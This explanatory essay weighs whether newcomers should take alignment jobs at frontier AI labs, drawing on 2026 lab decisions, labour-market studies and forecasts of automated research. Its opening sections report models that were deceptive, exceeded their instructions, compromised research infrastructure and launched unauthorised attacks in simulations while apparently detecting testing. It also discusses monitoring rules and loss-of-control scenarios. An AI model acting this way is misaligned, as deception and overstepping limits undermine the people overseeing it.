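| 20 July | Its agents had compromised its research infrastructure | Restricted its training systems, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy |
| 7 August | Internal tests could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra | Slowed the release to do more safety testing |
| 25 September | Its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites | Paused training of its latest models again |
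| 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra was highly deceptive and did more than people had asked it to | Cancelled the planned October release |

OpenAI's two training pauses followed incidents in the outside world, so they aren't evidence that research changed the company's mind. In the other two cases, the company acted on its own tests.

The August delay lasted less than four weeks. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, at first only for a limited set of organisations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

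GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest documented case of insiders changing a release. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that researchers raised concerns during internal testing and the company cancelled the launch weeks before it was due. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had fallen short on deception and on checking with people before going beyond what they had asked.

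The decision to scrap Astra 6.1 was expensive. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026), Jackson points out that OpenAI had to make it just before its annual developer event, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. The finding delayed the product line, but OpenAI plans to build later versions on the same base model and has since released GPT-6.2 Astra.

Most competent testers would notice if a model did badly on standard alignment tests, so it is unclear how much credit any one researcher deserves for finding the problem. The people with the most influence were probably those who had earlier persuaded the company to run such tests and to set a standard that a model could fail.

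They also had to pick good tests. On the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, UK AISI published its own results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released. Jackson reports that in simulations the model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, though its reasoning was uncertain and it also attacked targets it had described as real.

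Outsiders cannot tell how often staff win these arguments, because a company may announce that it cancelled a model for safety reasons but has no reason to announce that it overruled a warning. Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but still finds it "incredibly worrying" that a private company made it, since its rivals may be less careful.

### Rules that give staff a say

Some of OpenAI's new rules matter more for premise 5 than the individual decisions, because they let staff stop work without winning an argument each time. If a monitor detects that a model has probably broken out of an important security boundary, the safety, security and research teams get an alert. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

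Under that rule, uncertainty leads to a pause. In an ordinary meeting, a researcher who wasn't sure that a model was dangerous would probably lose the argument to a manager with a deadline. But the rule covers only suspected security breaches, so a researcher can't use it to stop a model because of a worrying experimental result.

OpenAI has also introduced what its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra calls "a blocking alignment evaluation process", which a model must go through before anyone in the company uses it. In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while staff did smaller runs and collected more evidence that the models were aligned. People who produce that evidence have some influence over when the company can scale up.

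Whoever writes the evaluation and sets the passing score may have more say over a model than someone who directs thousands of agents. Like the senior researcher's choice of measure, these decisions affect what the company's agents study, but they also affect which models the company uses. But the company made these rules and can change them. OpenAI says that people still decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy" its systems, but does not specify which people.

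### The case against joining

Joe Rogero, who tells software engineers not to work at any frontier lab, worries that a lab under pressure to release stronger models will keep the safety research that helps it do so and neglect the rest. Training models on human feedback, for instance, was an alignment technique that also turned out to be a breakthrough for selling chatbots. He doesn't expect the companies to force safety researchers to work on capabilities, but he concludes that most safety work at the labs makes further scaling possible or gives the company an excuse for it, and leaves the hardest problems unsolved.

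Rogero also thinks it is nearly impossible for a newcomer to steer a lab. They would have to reach an influential position without adopting the company's outlook, then push the company against its financial interests and survive the backlash long enough to achieve something. He thinks safety-minded people have already tried this and lost, and that those who remain have to use their influence carefully to keep their jobs.

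The superalignment team's history and OpenAI's preference for research on current models both support Rogero's argument. But a researcher can have a real say even over work that helps the company. Making the next model less deceptive is useful to OpenAI, which can't release a model that fails its tests, and people worried about AI should want it too. Rogero's argument is much stronger against someone who hopes to get a lab to fund research that would be useful only for far more capable systems, or that might show the company should stop.

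GPT-6.1 Astra is hard to square with his argument, because safety tests blocked a release instead of being used to justify it. He could fairly reply that OpenAI went straight on to the next version.

In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, made a similar argument in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to researchers he had trained and others who had built on his work. He wrote that the companies had given safety research a lower priority, and that this research sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He acknowledged "real reasons to continue", above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. He asked the researchers to consider honestly whether they wanted to be part of the effort.

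Bengio offers insiders an alternative. He founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. When he wrote that groups like his lacked time and "people like you", Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. He therefore has an interest in where insiders work, just as Anthropic has an interest in saying that safety research needs close contact with frontier models. He also describes how he once believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. Insiders who think they are steering their company should take that warning seriously, because it is hard to tell whether they have real influence or just find it comfortable to believe they do.

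### What the people who left said

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his post, in which he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Researchers had left with similar warnings before, but this time important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026).

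Coxon's job was to make models more capable, so the resignation is weak evidence of how much freedom safety researchers have. Coxon's description of the mood at work, which Bengio quotes, is more relevant. People had accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was "put their head down" and make their own work as safe as possible. Someone who thinks this way may have complete control over their own project and never try to influence anything else.

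Joe Benton's account is better evidence about safety research, because he had been on Anthropic's safety team. He left to join METR about two weeks before Coxon left. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he complains that competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety, not that anyone stopped him from studying what he wanted. He says many of his former colleagues want to do the right thing but feel trapped, because if their company stops, less conscientious people will take its place, and if it continues, they may take part in enormous harm. He thinks independent checks would change the companies' incentives, and that he can do more about this from outside.

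David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. Its actions between July and September partly support this. Still, Robinson's view deserves more weight than most, because the person who writes a lab's safety reports sees how it turns research into decisions.

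Condon reported that by 26 September the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves called for a slowdown. Their calls address only part of Coxon's criticism, which was about what the companies were doing.

These departures are weak evidence of how much say insiders have, because people who feel ignored are more likely to leave and write about it than people who get their way. Benton's former manager, Evan Hubinger, puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10% and stayed at Anthropic. He and Benton seem to agree about the danger but disagree about where they can do the most to reduce it.

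### The case for joining

On 28 July, over 1,100 employees of AI companies released an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. SmarterX, which produces a podcast about AI, later put the number of signatures at more than 1,300. Since so many employees are worried enough to say so in public, at least some of the labs look quite different from the company in Shlegeris's scenario, and a newcomer who raised a concern would probably find allies.

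The signatories were asking the government to act, though, which suggests that many of them did not expect their employers to slow down alone. The letter was also about the pace of development, not which safety research the labs should fund. OpenAI had begun restricting its training systems eight days before the letter came out, so the letter can't have caused that decision.

80,000 Hours' case for joining a frontier lab hardly depends on being able to steer the company. It argues that alignment research, some policy work and protecting model weights from theft can be among the best ways to reduce the risk, even at a company that is making things more dangerous overall. The advantage of these jobs is that a researcher can do better work with stronger models, more compute and better colleagues. It advises readers to avoid most other jobs at a frontier lab, including sales, fundraising and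 making models more powerful, unless they have great trust in the company's leaders.

80,000 Hours says that wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to take a job there, and treats such influence as a bonus. Employees can complain internally or resign, but 80,000 Hours thinks this will often make no difference and could backfire. It suggests spending almost all of one's working time doing the job well, since criticism is much more persuasive when it comes from a high performer.

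Its guide dates mostly from August 2024, before labs had research agents on today's scale. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are a reason to be somewhat more hopeful about influence than the guide suggests, but Todd still had no simple answer that year.

On this view, premise 5 is easier to satisfy than it seems. An alignment researcher who can choose good problems for a few hundred agents, and whose company uses some of the results, has a real say in the research even if they never influence a budget or a release. A newcomer can much more realistically hope to do this than to stop a dangerous model. It depends on keeping the job they were hired for, and 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reducing roles try out for different ones. An applicant should ask who sets the team's compute budget, how often the company reviews it, and whether the team runs any test that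 a model has to pass before release.

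## Are entry-level research jobs shrinking?

Premise 6 is that a person who starts now can reach a useful position in time. The usual way into research is a junior job, in which a newcomer cleans data, debugs code and runs experiments that someone else designed. Agents now do a lot of this work. If labs stop hiring people to do it, today's newcomers could lose their route to senior jobs.

The claim that entry-level jobs are shrinking can mean four different things. A fellowship could take more people while asking more of each, and a lab could hire as many juniors as before but leave them with nobody to learn from.

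| What is shrinking | Data that would show it | What can look the same |
|---|---|---|
| The number of junior openings | Junior hires and job adverts, compared with senior ones | A general hiring freeze, which hits newcomers first |
| The share of newcomers who qualify, because the bar is higher | Requirements in junior adverts, and the experience of the people who get the jobs | More applicants for the same number of places |
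| The simple tasks within a junior job | Task lists in adverts, or records of who does what | A change in how employers write adverts |
| The chance to learn from senior colleagues | Hours of contact and feedback, and how well newcomers work later | Seniors spending less time on trivial questions |

Economists have measured the number of openings far better than the rest.

### Young workers on US payrolls

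In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from a fixed set of firms to follow between 3.5 and 5 million US workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by AI exposure, an estimate of how far language models could take over an occupation's tasks.

Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the three least exposed groups, it rose by about 10%. Employment in the most exposed groups is now about 19% lower than if it had grown as much as in the least exposed groups (89 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.81). This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

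The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. Quits and dismissals among young workers fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones. Young people who already had these jobs mostly kept them.

The type of AI use seems to matter too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of what people ask Claude to do, and found that the declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to it. Employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers, in occupations where people mostly use AI to help with their own work. New graduates have plenty of knowledge that can be written down but little of the kind people pick up through practice. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the same research, suggests that AI is better at replacing the first kind.

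They don't claim to have measured AI's effect. When they compared the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed fifth, the result depended a good deal on which other factors they controlled for. The figures below are for 22- to 25-year-olds at firms in the data since 2018, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Allowing for | Change relative to the least exposed jobs | 95% interval |
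|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | −26 to −10 |
| Working from home | −15.2 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 points | −19 to +3 |

Controlling for education makes the most difference. Perhaps graduates have struggled for reasons unrelated to AI, and the exposed occupations happen to employ a lot of them. Or perhaps AI is good at exactly what a degree teaches, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. The paper reports a similar gap among jobs that don't require a degree, which slightly favours the second explanation. It also gives two caveats. The gap is larger in its payroll data than in national surveys, and exposed and less exposed jobs had already diverged somewhat before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic.

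### Firms that adopt AI

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) compares firms instead of occupations. It uses LinkedIn résumés from about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms, and counts a firm as an adopter if the firm had advertised at least one job for someone to build generative AI into its work. About 4% of the firms qualified, but they tended to be large and accounted for 16% of employment.

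In the May 2026 version, junior employment at adopters fell by about 9% relative to other firms over the six quarters from the start of 2023, while senior employment kept growing. Slower hiring again explains most of the fall. The definition of an adopter misses firms whose staff use AI but that never advertised for it, so the true effect could be larger.

The paper's model of why this happens is useful for thinking about research jobs. In the model, AI takes over some of juniors' simple tasks. It also speeds up the tasks they keep, so a firm may need fewer people to do them. But AI can help juniors more than seniors, which may make juniors good enough to take over some senior work. Only this last effect offsets the job losses.

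To see which effects were real, Hosseini and Lichtinger matched the text of job adverts to a standard list of tasks. After 2023, tasks that AI can do became less likely to appear in adopters' junior adverts, with no similar change in senior ones. This is direct evidence that junior jobs are coming to include fewer simple tasks. They found no measurable movement of senior tasks into junior adverts.

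But junior hiring began to fall within months of ChatGPT's release, before most firms could have automated much. The paper suggests that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to do soon, since it is easier not to hire someone than to dismiss them later, though it can't test this directly. If the explanation is right, some of the lost jobs may come back where firms overestimated what AI could do.

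### The missing white-collar jobs

A November 2026 report covers a much wider group of workers. It comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. Its main finding, as described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), is that the US has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs and would have had 33.4 million if growth had continued as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. According to the report, the missing workers were never hired in the first place.

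The 1.5 million figure is weak evidence about AI, because a comparison with the pre-2020 trend can't separate the effect of AI from everything else that has changed since. The paper mentions two of those other changes, higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

According to the report, in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job adverts in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021. Across the whole economy, that share barely changed. If 20% of adverts had been entry-level, a fall of 3% to 8% would leave between 18.4% and 19.4%. A newcomer would hardly notice that difference, though the total number of adverts may also have fallen.

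Government records show a similar pattern. In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) used US Census Bureau data on employers and workers to compare industries within states. In the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because hiring dropped immediately. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because firms were replacing staff in a smaller workforce. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), another Census working paper, found that for new graduates in the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by five percentage points and earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. ProMarket reports that exposed employers in Sweden have also slowed junior hiring without laying off many people.

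### Interest rates, remote work and the pandemic boom

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that interest rates explain the decline better than AI does. Both are economists at Google, which has an interest in the answer. They point out that job adverts for the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, just as the US central bank began raising rates and more than six months before ChatGPT was released. They also found that junior and senior adverts in those occupations fell roughly in parallel.

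A general hiring freeze can look as if it targets young workers. Suppose an occupation has the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and employers hire and dismiss nobody for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. Every older group stays the same size because younger colleagues age into it.

They were responding to an early version of the payroll study, and the newer data resolve some of their objections. Controlling for interest rates barely changes the estimate, and the gap has kept widening long after rates peaked. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that firms cut hiring of exposed young workers by more than the normal ageing of the group can explain. Tucker estimates that changes in monetary policy could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment. Interest rates may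 well help explain why the decline started so early, but they are a poor explanation for why it was still growing in 2026.

The later decline also can't simply be firms undoing the pandemic hiring boom, because exposed occupations had already returned to about their earlier position relative to other jobs by November 2022. The pattern remains when technology firms and computer occupations are left out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also report that their results broadly hold up when they consider outsourcing, which weakens the case that offshoring is to blame.

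Remote work is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the decline in early-career hiring. Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million matched records of workers and employers and 407 million job adverts in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia. By 2025, the share of new hires going to early-career workers was 8% to 11% lower than in 2019. According to the University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI* (2026), a job's exposure to remote work predicted the decline well, and the apparent effect of AI largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for remote work.

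Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work and still found a gap of about 15 points. The results may differ partly because Brynjolfsson's team counted the young people employed in an occupation, while Lambert and Schindler looked at how each year's new hires divided between early-career and experienced workers. Jobs exposed to AI also tend to be jobs people can do from home, so the effects of AI and remote work are hard to separate with any method.

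Iscenko and Curto Millet also cite Danish research by Humlum and Vestergaard, who found that AI had no effect on workers' earnings or hours and did not cause the fall in early-career employment in Denmark. Still, several independent datasets show a fall in hiring of young people in exposed jobs. AI probably explains some of it, but it would be wrong to blame AI for the whole 19%.

### A higher bar

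Job adverts also suggest that employers expect more from applicants for the remaining entry-level jobs. The consultancy PwC analysed more than a billion adverts in 27 countries. *AI Upends Entry-Level Job Market* reports that between 2019 and 2025, AI-exposed entry-level jobs that required skills such as leadership and critical judgement grew by 35%, while comparable jobs that had not changed in this way shrank by 10%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Entry-level work didn't disappear, PwC finds with 'seniorization'*, describes the result as entry-level work that young people can't get.

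Job adverts describe the candidate an employer hopes for, so these figures don't show that employers turned away people who would have got the job in 2019. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* offers slightly more direct evidence. It attributes most of young workers' recent difficulties to the business cycle, but a meaningful share to growing demand for AI skills, which raises the requirements for a first job.

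AI can also make jobs easier to enter by reducing the technical skill they require. In *The Expertise Upheaval*, Sigelman, Fuller and colleagues (2025) expect this to happen in some jobs, while others become harder to enter because the junior tasks disappear. Either could happen in alignment research. Someone who can't write good training code can now have an agent write it, but judging whether the resulting experiment means anything still takes experience.

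### Places in alignment research

Alignment research is too small a field to appear separately in any of these studies, but there are figures for AI jobs in general. *Need to Know Briefing*, a digest from the staffing firm Kelly Services, reports an analysis of more than 161,000 LinkedIn adverts by large companies, in which 71% of AI-related adverts were for senior positions and 13% were open to juniors. Because this is a single snapshot, it can't show whether junior jobs are disappearing.

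Much better numbers come from MATS, a fellowship that pairs people entering AI safety with experienced mentors, some of them at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026 and about 120 (roughly one in 18) got offers, according to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*.

The odds of getting a fellowship are poor, but the number of places is growing. In its call for summer 2026 applications, MATS said it had supported 446 fellows over four years, or about 110 a year. It then added its first autumn programme as part of a move to three programmes a year. If each takes about 120 people, MATS will offer about 360 places a year.

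Competition could still get worse. If MATS cut its summer places by 19%, the size of the gap in the payroll data, an applicant's odds would fall from one in 18 to about one in 23. If the number of applicants doubled instead, the odds would fall to one in 37. Graduates who can't find ordinary software jobs may well apply for alignment fellowships, so the decline in those jobs could make alignment research harder to enter even while the field grows.

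Most fellows seem to stay in the field. MATS says 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. In its summer call, it put the share in AI safety or security at about 80%. The small difference could come from larger cohorts, a different way of counting or a harder job market. Neither figure measures how many alumni have permanent jobs or work at a frontier lab. MATS also surveyed 123 alumni in 2025, but warns that respondents were disproportionately engaged and successful.

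A fellowship is also temporary, and a donor may fund it because it trains someone, whereas a lab hires only people whose work it wants or expects to want later. Growth at MATS therefore shows that more people can start in alignment research, but it doesn't show whether labs will hire more of them afterwards.

### How MATS chooses among 2,200 people

The summer selection process gives some idea of what newcomers have to show. A language model first removed applicants who clearly fell short. For the empirical track, language models then graded applications and combined the grades into a score:

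score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

MATS multiplied the research grade by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant, 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area and 0.60 if it was distant. An applicant with distant experience would therefore score 20% lower overall than one with directly relevant experience and the same grade in all three parts. This makes it harder for someone changing fields to get in, but not impossible. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* is by someone who got into the OpenAI safety stream for autumn 2026 without any machine-learning experience on their résumé.

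MATS also tried to test research judgement. In an optional exercise, 393 applicants evaluated a hypothetical research direction. Of those whose answers exceeded expectations, 47% later ranked high enough with mentors for an offer or a place on the waiting list, compared with 12% of those whose answers fell below expectations.

The test was still a weak guide. When an applicant the mentors had ranked was paired with one they hadn't, the ranked applicant had the higher test score about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The ordinary application score did about as well, at 62%. The two scores were almost unrelated, so combining them might work better than using either alone. But the exercise only tried to predict which applicants the mentors would prefer, and nobody has compared the scores with the quality of the fellows' later research.

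The 24 applicants whom graders flagged for misusing AI scored 64.2 on average, almost the same as the 64.4 of the best honest group. With so few people, this could be partly chance, but it suggests that employers may soon learn little about applicants from written exercises done at home. Employers who can't trust such tests may rely more on past work and personal recommendations, which newcomers are least likely to have.

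### Junior tasks and help sessions at OpenAI

The evidence that junior tasks are shrinking is much stronger at the labs. The automated "research intern" that OpenAI announced in September does much the same work as many human interns. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researcher Says GPT-5.6 is Better at AI Research* that OpenAI's Noam Brown had already rated GPT-5.6 above most human interns at AI research.

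That doesn't mean OpenAI has stopped hiring interns. Labs take on interns partly to find future employees, and an agent that does an intern's work can't serve that purpose. But a lab now gets less for its money during the internship. Patrick Harker, who ran the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia for a decade, makes a similar point about jobs in general in *Entry-level jobs were actually secret apprenticeships all along* (2026). He argues that employers used to subsidize training by paying beginners to do routine work, which taught them the trade, and that AI has cut this subsidy.

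Learning from senior colleagues may be declining as well. Several OpenAI teams held office hours where researchers could get help when their experiments went wrong. The teams reported that attendance fell during 2026, and one stopped holding sessions. Researchers also posted fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and as far as OpenAI knows, they didn't take their questions to another channel run by people. OpenAI presents this as good news, because its agents are now very good at fixing research infrastructure problems.

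People learning to do research could lose out when an agent fixes their bugs in two minutes, because they no longer have a reason to discuss a broken experiment with an experienced colleague. Besides helping with the bug, the colleague might ask why they are running the experiment at all, or mention that another team tried it last year.

OpenAI's evidence for such a loss is thin. Empty office hours show only that people ask one another for less technical help, and colleagues may now spend the time they save discussing which experiments are worth running. The sessions were also for everyone in research, so the people who stopped coming may not have been juniors. To find out whether the loss is real, a lab would have to record how much feedback on research questions its new staff get, then test whether they become better at spotting flawed experiments.

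The fellowships are a partial substitute. MATS has about 100 mentors for about 120 fellows, so a fellow may get more attention from a senior researcher than a new employee at a busy company would. But the fellowship lasts only a few months.

### The fellows who ran the agents

Some of the best evidence that newcomers still have a place comes from the research that automated junior work. Anthropic fellows worked on both the April and August studies, in which people chose the problems and the measures of success, and agents ran the experiments.

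In a traditional research group, a senior scientist would usually make those choices. Hosseini and Lichtinger found no sign of senior tasks moving into junior job adverts across the economy, but something similar seems to have happened here. Fellows with little authority ran the equivalent of a small research group because agents served as the staff.

More people can now afford to try this. MATS offered each summer 2026 fellow $12,000 for compute and had raised the amount to $24,000 by winter 2027. The whole April experiment cost about $18,000, so one fellow could repeat it with the larger budget.

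These examples come from a small group of fellows in Anthropic's highly selective programme, who had the company's support and may already have had years of research experience. Failed projects also rarely become well-known papers. The two studies show that some people without a permanent job at a lab can direct agents well, but they don't show how many could or how many a lab would want. If one fellow with five agents can do what used to take a team of six, a lab could hire six people and run six times as many projects, or it could hire only one.

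The claim that labs will hire fewer junior alignment researchers is therefore an extrapolation, mostly from software, customer service and office work. Alignment differs from those fields in ways that should help newcomers. Philanthropists pay to train people for it, new organisations such as Resolution are hiring, and much of its work is too poorly defined to hand over to an AI agent.

But the labs also have an unusually good reason to stop hiring for work they expect to automate, as Hosseini and Lichtinger suspect other firms are doing. A manager at OpenAI who believes the company will have its automated researcher by March 2028 may see little point in hiring someone who needs two years of training, even if that person could be useful now.

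## How long people will direct the work, and whether newcomers can arrive in time

Newcomers have the same reason as that manager to doubt that a long training is worthwhile. Two years of training will help them only if labs still need people to direct the research when they finish. The directing period starts when agents do most alignment research and ends at hand-off. According to premise 6, someone who starts now can reach a useful position before hand-off.

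The period in which people direct automated alignment research has only partly begun. When a fault has a good benchmark, agents already do most of the search for a fix, but Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August. In September, OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

### What counts as hand-off

After hand-off, in Carlsmith's sense, people no longer do anything meaningful to keep the research sound. They might still contribute to other kinds of safety, but they would be obsolete as alignment researchers.

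People may still be useful after agents become better than any human researcher, because a person who is worse than an agent at every part of research can still notice some of its mistakes. If the agents' own checks let through 5% of flawed results and people catch one in five of those, the share that gets through falls to 4%. That reduction is worthwhile if a flawed result could lead a lab to deploy a dangerous model.

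People can oversee the agents without slowing them down if, as Carlsmith suggests, they review the work as it appears and step in only when they find a problem. But they have to find it in time. If a reviewer takes a week to spot a flaw, the lab can usually redo a week of experiments. If the lab has already given a more capable model new powers because of the flawed result, it may have no way to fix the mistake.

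Carlsmith expects the role people keep to depend in practice on trade-offs, such as whether a little extra safety is worth a loss of competitiveness. A lab could therefore hand off the work while people were still useful, because it no longer wanted to wait for them.

### How long a task agents can finish

The best-known measure of agents' progress is METR's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when a model succeeds at it half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

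If that rate continued, the horizon would reach a working month (about 167 hours) around September 2027 and a working year (2,000 hours) in the autumn of 2028. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% however the analysis handled the uncertainty in the human completion times. The horizons were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make them too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. At the current rate, an error that large would move the dates by about four months. The analysis could not test whether METR had used stronger people to time the harder tasks. If it had, the doubling time could be wrong too.

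People would still have plenty to do if agents reached a time horizon of a month. An agent with that horizon finishes month-long tasks half the time, so someone, or something, must check which attempts succeeded. METR avoids this difficulty by using tasks with checkable answers.

METR also tested the models on tasks that call for judgement, and they did worse. When it asked them to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks are more like the work that would remain for people during the directing period than a 27-hour software task is.

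### Forecasts of automated research

OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It would work "under human supervision" on deep learning and alignment, so meeting the target would not mean handing the research over to AI.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project expect a stronger system sooner. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) says a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. By their definition, this is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers with no AI. Even then, AI and people together might do better than either alone, and a lab that thought so would keep some people on.

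| Who | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher under human supervision | March 2028 (a target) |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers preferable to the best human team without AI | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
| Jack Clark | Automated AI research and development | 60% chance by the end of 2028 |
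| Ajeya Cotra | AI better than the best experts at any task done on a computer | Early 2030s |

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to reach their date. They got July or September 2027 by extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement, and mid-2028 by extending the growth in staff's estimates of how much AI helps them. Their full model gave February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate of the current speed-up at Anthropic.

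That estimate was the biggest influence on the new forecast. METR guessed that AI explained perhaps 80% of the acceleration it had measured, which Lifland and colleagues convert to a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. But the forecasters could not examine the evidence Anthropic had redacted.

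Their forecast has also changed a lot in a short time. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. His version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as the one they now think has happened. They may well have been right to change their minds, but a newcomer planning two years of training should allow for another change that large in either direction.

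### Why people may stop checking earlier or later

These forecasts are all about what AI will be able to do, but hand-off also depends on what labs decide. A lab that fears losing to a rival could stop checking its agents' work before the agents deserve that much trust, and a cautious lab could keep checking for years after they had overtaken its staff.

The choice may not be explicit. Suppose 10,000 agents work in teams of five, and each team takes two days to finish a project. Together they finish 1,000 projects a day. If a person needs a day to check each result, a lab with 50 checkers could examine 5% of them. If the number of agents then grew tenfold and the staff did not, the checkers could examine only 0.5%. The lab might still describe its research as supervised, even as people had less and less effect on its quality.

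People could also lose the two parts of their role at different times. Agents might learn to choose good experiments while people are still better at noticing that an honesty test doesn't measure honesty. People could hand over research on scorable problems to agents years before they hand over work on overall safety assessments.

The period of human direction could also end because people lose control of the research to a superhuman AI researcher. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align such a system.

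On the shortest forecasts, agents could start doing most alignment research and surpass the best human researchers within the same year. People would then do nearly all of their directing after the agents had surpassed them. Anyone who expects this and still wants to direct agents is relying on Carlsmith's claim that people can keep a meaningful role at that stage.

### What a waiting period would add

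Governments could pass laws that extend the time in which people direct the work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes several rules for frontier labs. Under one of them, a company that trains a much more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei says AI can't yet build its own successors without human intervention and understanding but may be able to soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to let it do so.

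Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), the gap between 14 and 60 days is a sign of the pressure on labs to keep pace with one another.

Two analyses estimate how much time the waits would gain: Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) and Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026).

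| Wait | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

The estimates agree quite well, but both come from the AI Futures Project's model, so the agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Gould and Bostock explain that the delay is short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Lifland's estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model.

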